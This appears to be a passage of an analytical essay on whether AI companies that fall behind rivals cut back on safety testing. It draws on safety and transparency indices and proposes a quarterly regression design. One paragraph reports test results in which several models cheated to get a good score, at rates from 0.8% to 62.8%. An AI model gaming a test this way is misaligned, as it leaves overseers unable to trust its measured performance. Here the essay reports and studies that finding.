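| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | no |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | no |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | no |
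| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | no |

The three companies that have held the lead on Epoch's capability index since 2023 are also the top three of the nine companies graded on safety. If safety were unrelated to capability, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The gap is also clear in risk assessment, the part of the safety index that covers testing for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while the other four failed.

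Laggards seem to test and document less. However, the index relies on what companies publish or tell the institute, and the four lowest scores belong to the four companies that didn't answer its survey, so a secretive company may test more than its score reflects. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best scores and still had the break-ins of 2026, so better testing doesn't necessarily mean less danger if the models are also more capable.

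Companies with more capable models don't always disclose more about them either. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, that scores companies on what they reveal about their main models. IBM, which doesn't compete for the most capable model, scored 95 out of 100. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI scored 14.

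The evidence from models' behavior is also mixed. According to the commentator Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were level on Epoch's index in November 2026. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases and Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, but Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to manipulate. How a model behaves depends on much more than how carefully the company tests it.

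### Position in the race or company culture

Companies that are usually ahead may be more careful whether they are leading or behind. Suppose Company A tests its models for 40 days when it is leading and 36 when it is behind, while Company B tests for 12 days when leading and 10 when behind. A leads 80% of the time and B the other 20%. The average leader then tests for 34.4 days and the average laggard for 15.2. Someone who compared these averages would conclude that falling behind cuts testing by about 19 days, when it cuts testing by only 4 days at A and 2 at B.

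Following each company as its position changes is more informative. Anthropic ranked no higher than third on Epoch's index in November 2025, behind Google and OpenAI, yet it had the best safety score that December. Its score was almost the same the following summer, when evidence collection ended six days before Claude Fable 5 took the capability lead. Anthropic's culture, or its wish to keep a reputation for safety, explains these scores better than its position does.

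Meta's record is more consistent with an effect of competitive position on safety. Meta roughly halved its gap with the leader between April 2025 and April 2026, and its safety score rose between the two editions. But Meta had also published a fuller safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies did this as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been responding to regulators.

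xAI was behind in both periods, so being behind can't by itself explain why its score fell by almost half. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the second edition, so small changes in score may reflect the new method more than changes at the companies.

Late safety reports are also hard to interpret, because whether a developer was ahead or behind can depend on when we measure its position. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its documentation about three weeks later, although the model had taken the lead on Epoch's index. Google's delay looks like carelessness by a leader if we use its position after the release, but by a laggard if we use its position when it made its plans, since it was then behind OpenAI.

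### The data a proper test would need

A proper test would follow each developer quarter by quarter and record its position before it decided what to research and how long to test. The simplest version would estimate this equation twice, with research risk on the left the first time and safety risk the second:

risk next quarter = company's usual level + industry-wide change + b₁ × shortfall from own past + b₂ × shortfall from rivals + b₃ × years of cash left

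The company's usual level accounts for lasting differences in culture, and the industry-wide change accounts for events that affect every company, such as a new law. A positive b₂ would mean that a company takes more risk than usual when it is further behind its rivals.

The shortfalls should use the scores that managers could see at the time, and should also cover fixed targets and goals other than capability.

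Public scores alone couldn't show whether managers compare their company with its best rival or with the average of its rivals. Suppose the leader scores 155 and two laggards score 152 and 149. Measured from the best rival, the laggards' shortfalls are 3 and 6 points. Measured from the average of each company's rivals, they are 0 and 4.5. The lower-scoring laggard is further behind on either measure, so once the equation removes industry-wide changes, the two standards make nearly the same predictions about laggards. Researchers would need internal documents to learn which standard managers use.

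Researchers could measure research risk by asking experts who don't know the developer's position to predict each project's result before it starts. If the experts expect a routine training run to add 2 to 5 points to the score, the range is 3 points wide. If they expect a new design to change the score by −4 to +9 points, the range is 13 points wide. A developer that gives 10% of its computing power to the new design and the rest to routine work has an average range of 4 points, weighted by computing power. If it raises that share to 30% after losing the lead, the average rises to 6. Under this measure, Llama 4 would count as a gamble only if experts had predicted a wide range of results for it beforehand.

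Safety risk needs separate measures, such as the days between finishing a model and releasing it, the share of planned tests completed, the time outside testers had with the model, and the flaws users found after release. Counting incidents alone wouldn't be enough, because widely used models have more opportunities to cause harm and some companies disclose more than others.

The greatest obstacle is the small number of companies. Seven developers followed for four years would give 112 quarterly observations. In other industries, the average correlation between performance below the aspiration level and a company's response is only −0.076. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, researchers would need about 1,360 independent observations, or 48 years of quarterly data on seven developers. With 112, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.26 or stronger.

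Surprise releases offer a more practical test. Suppose developers record a planned testing period for each model before they know what a rival is about to release. If they normally complete 28 of 30 planned days, but only 22 when a rival unexpectedly takes the lead during testing, the surprise has shortened testing by about 6 days. This comparison uses each company's own plan, so a generally careful company wouldn't distort it. It would also need the test results, because a developer may stop early when it finds no problems, or extend its tests when it finds a serious one.
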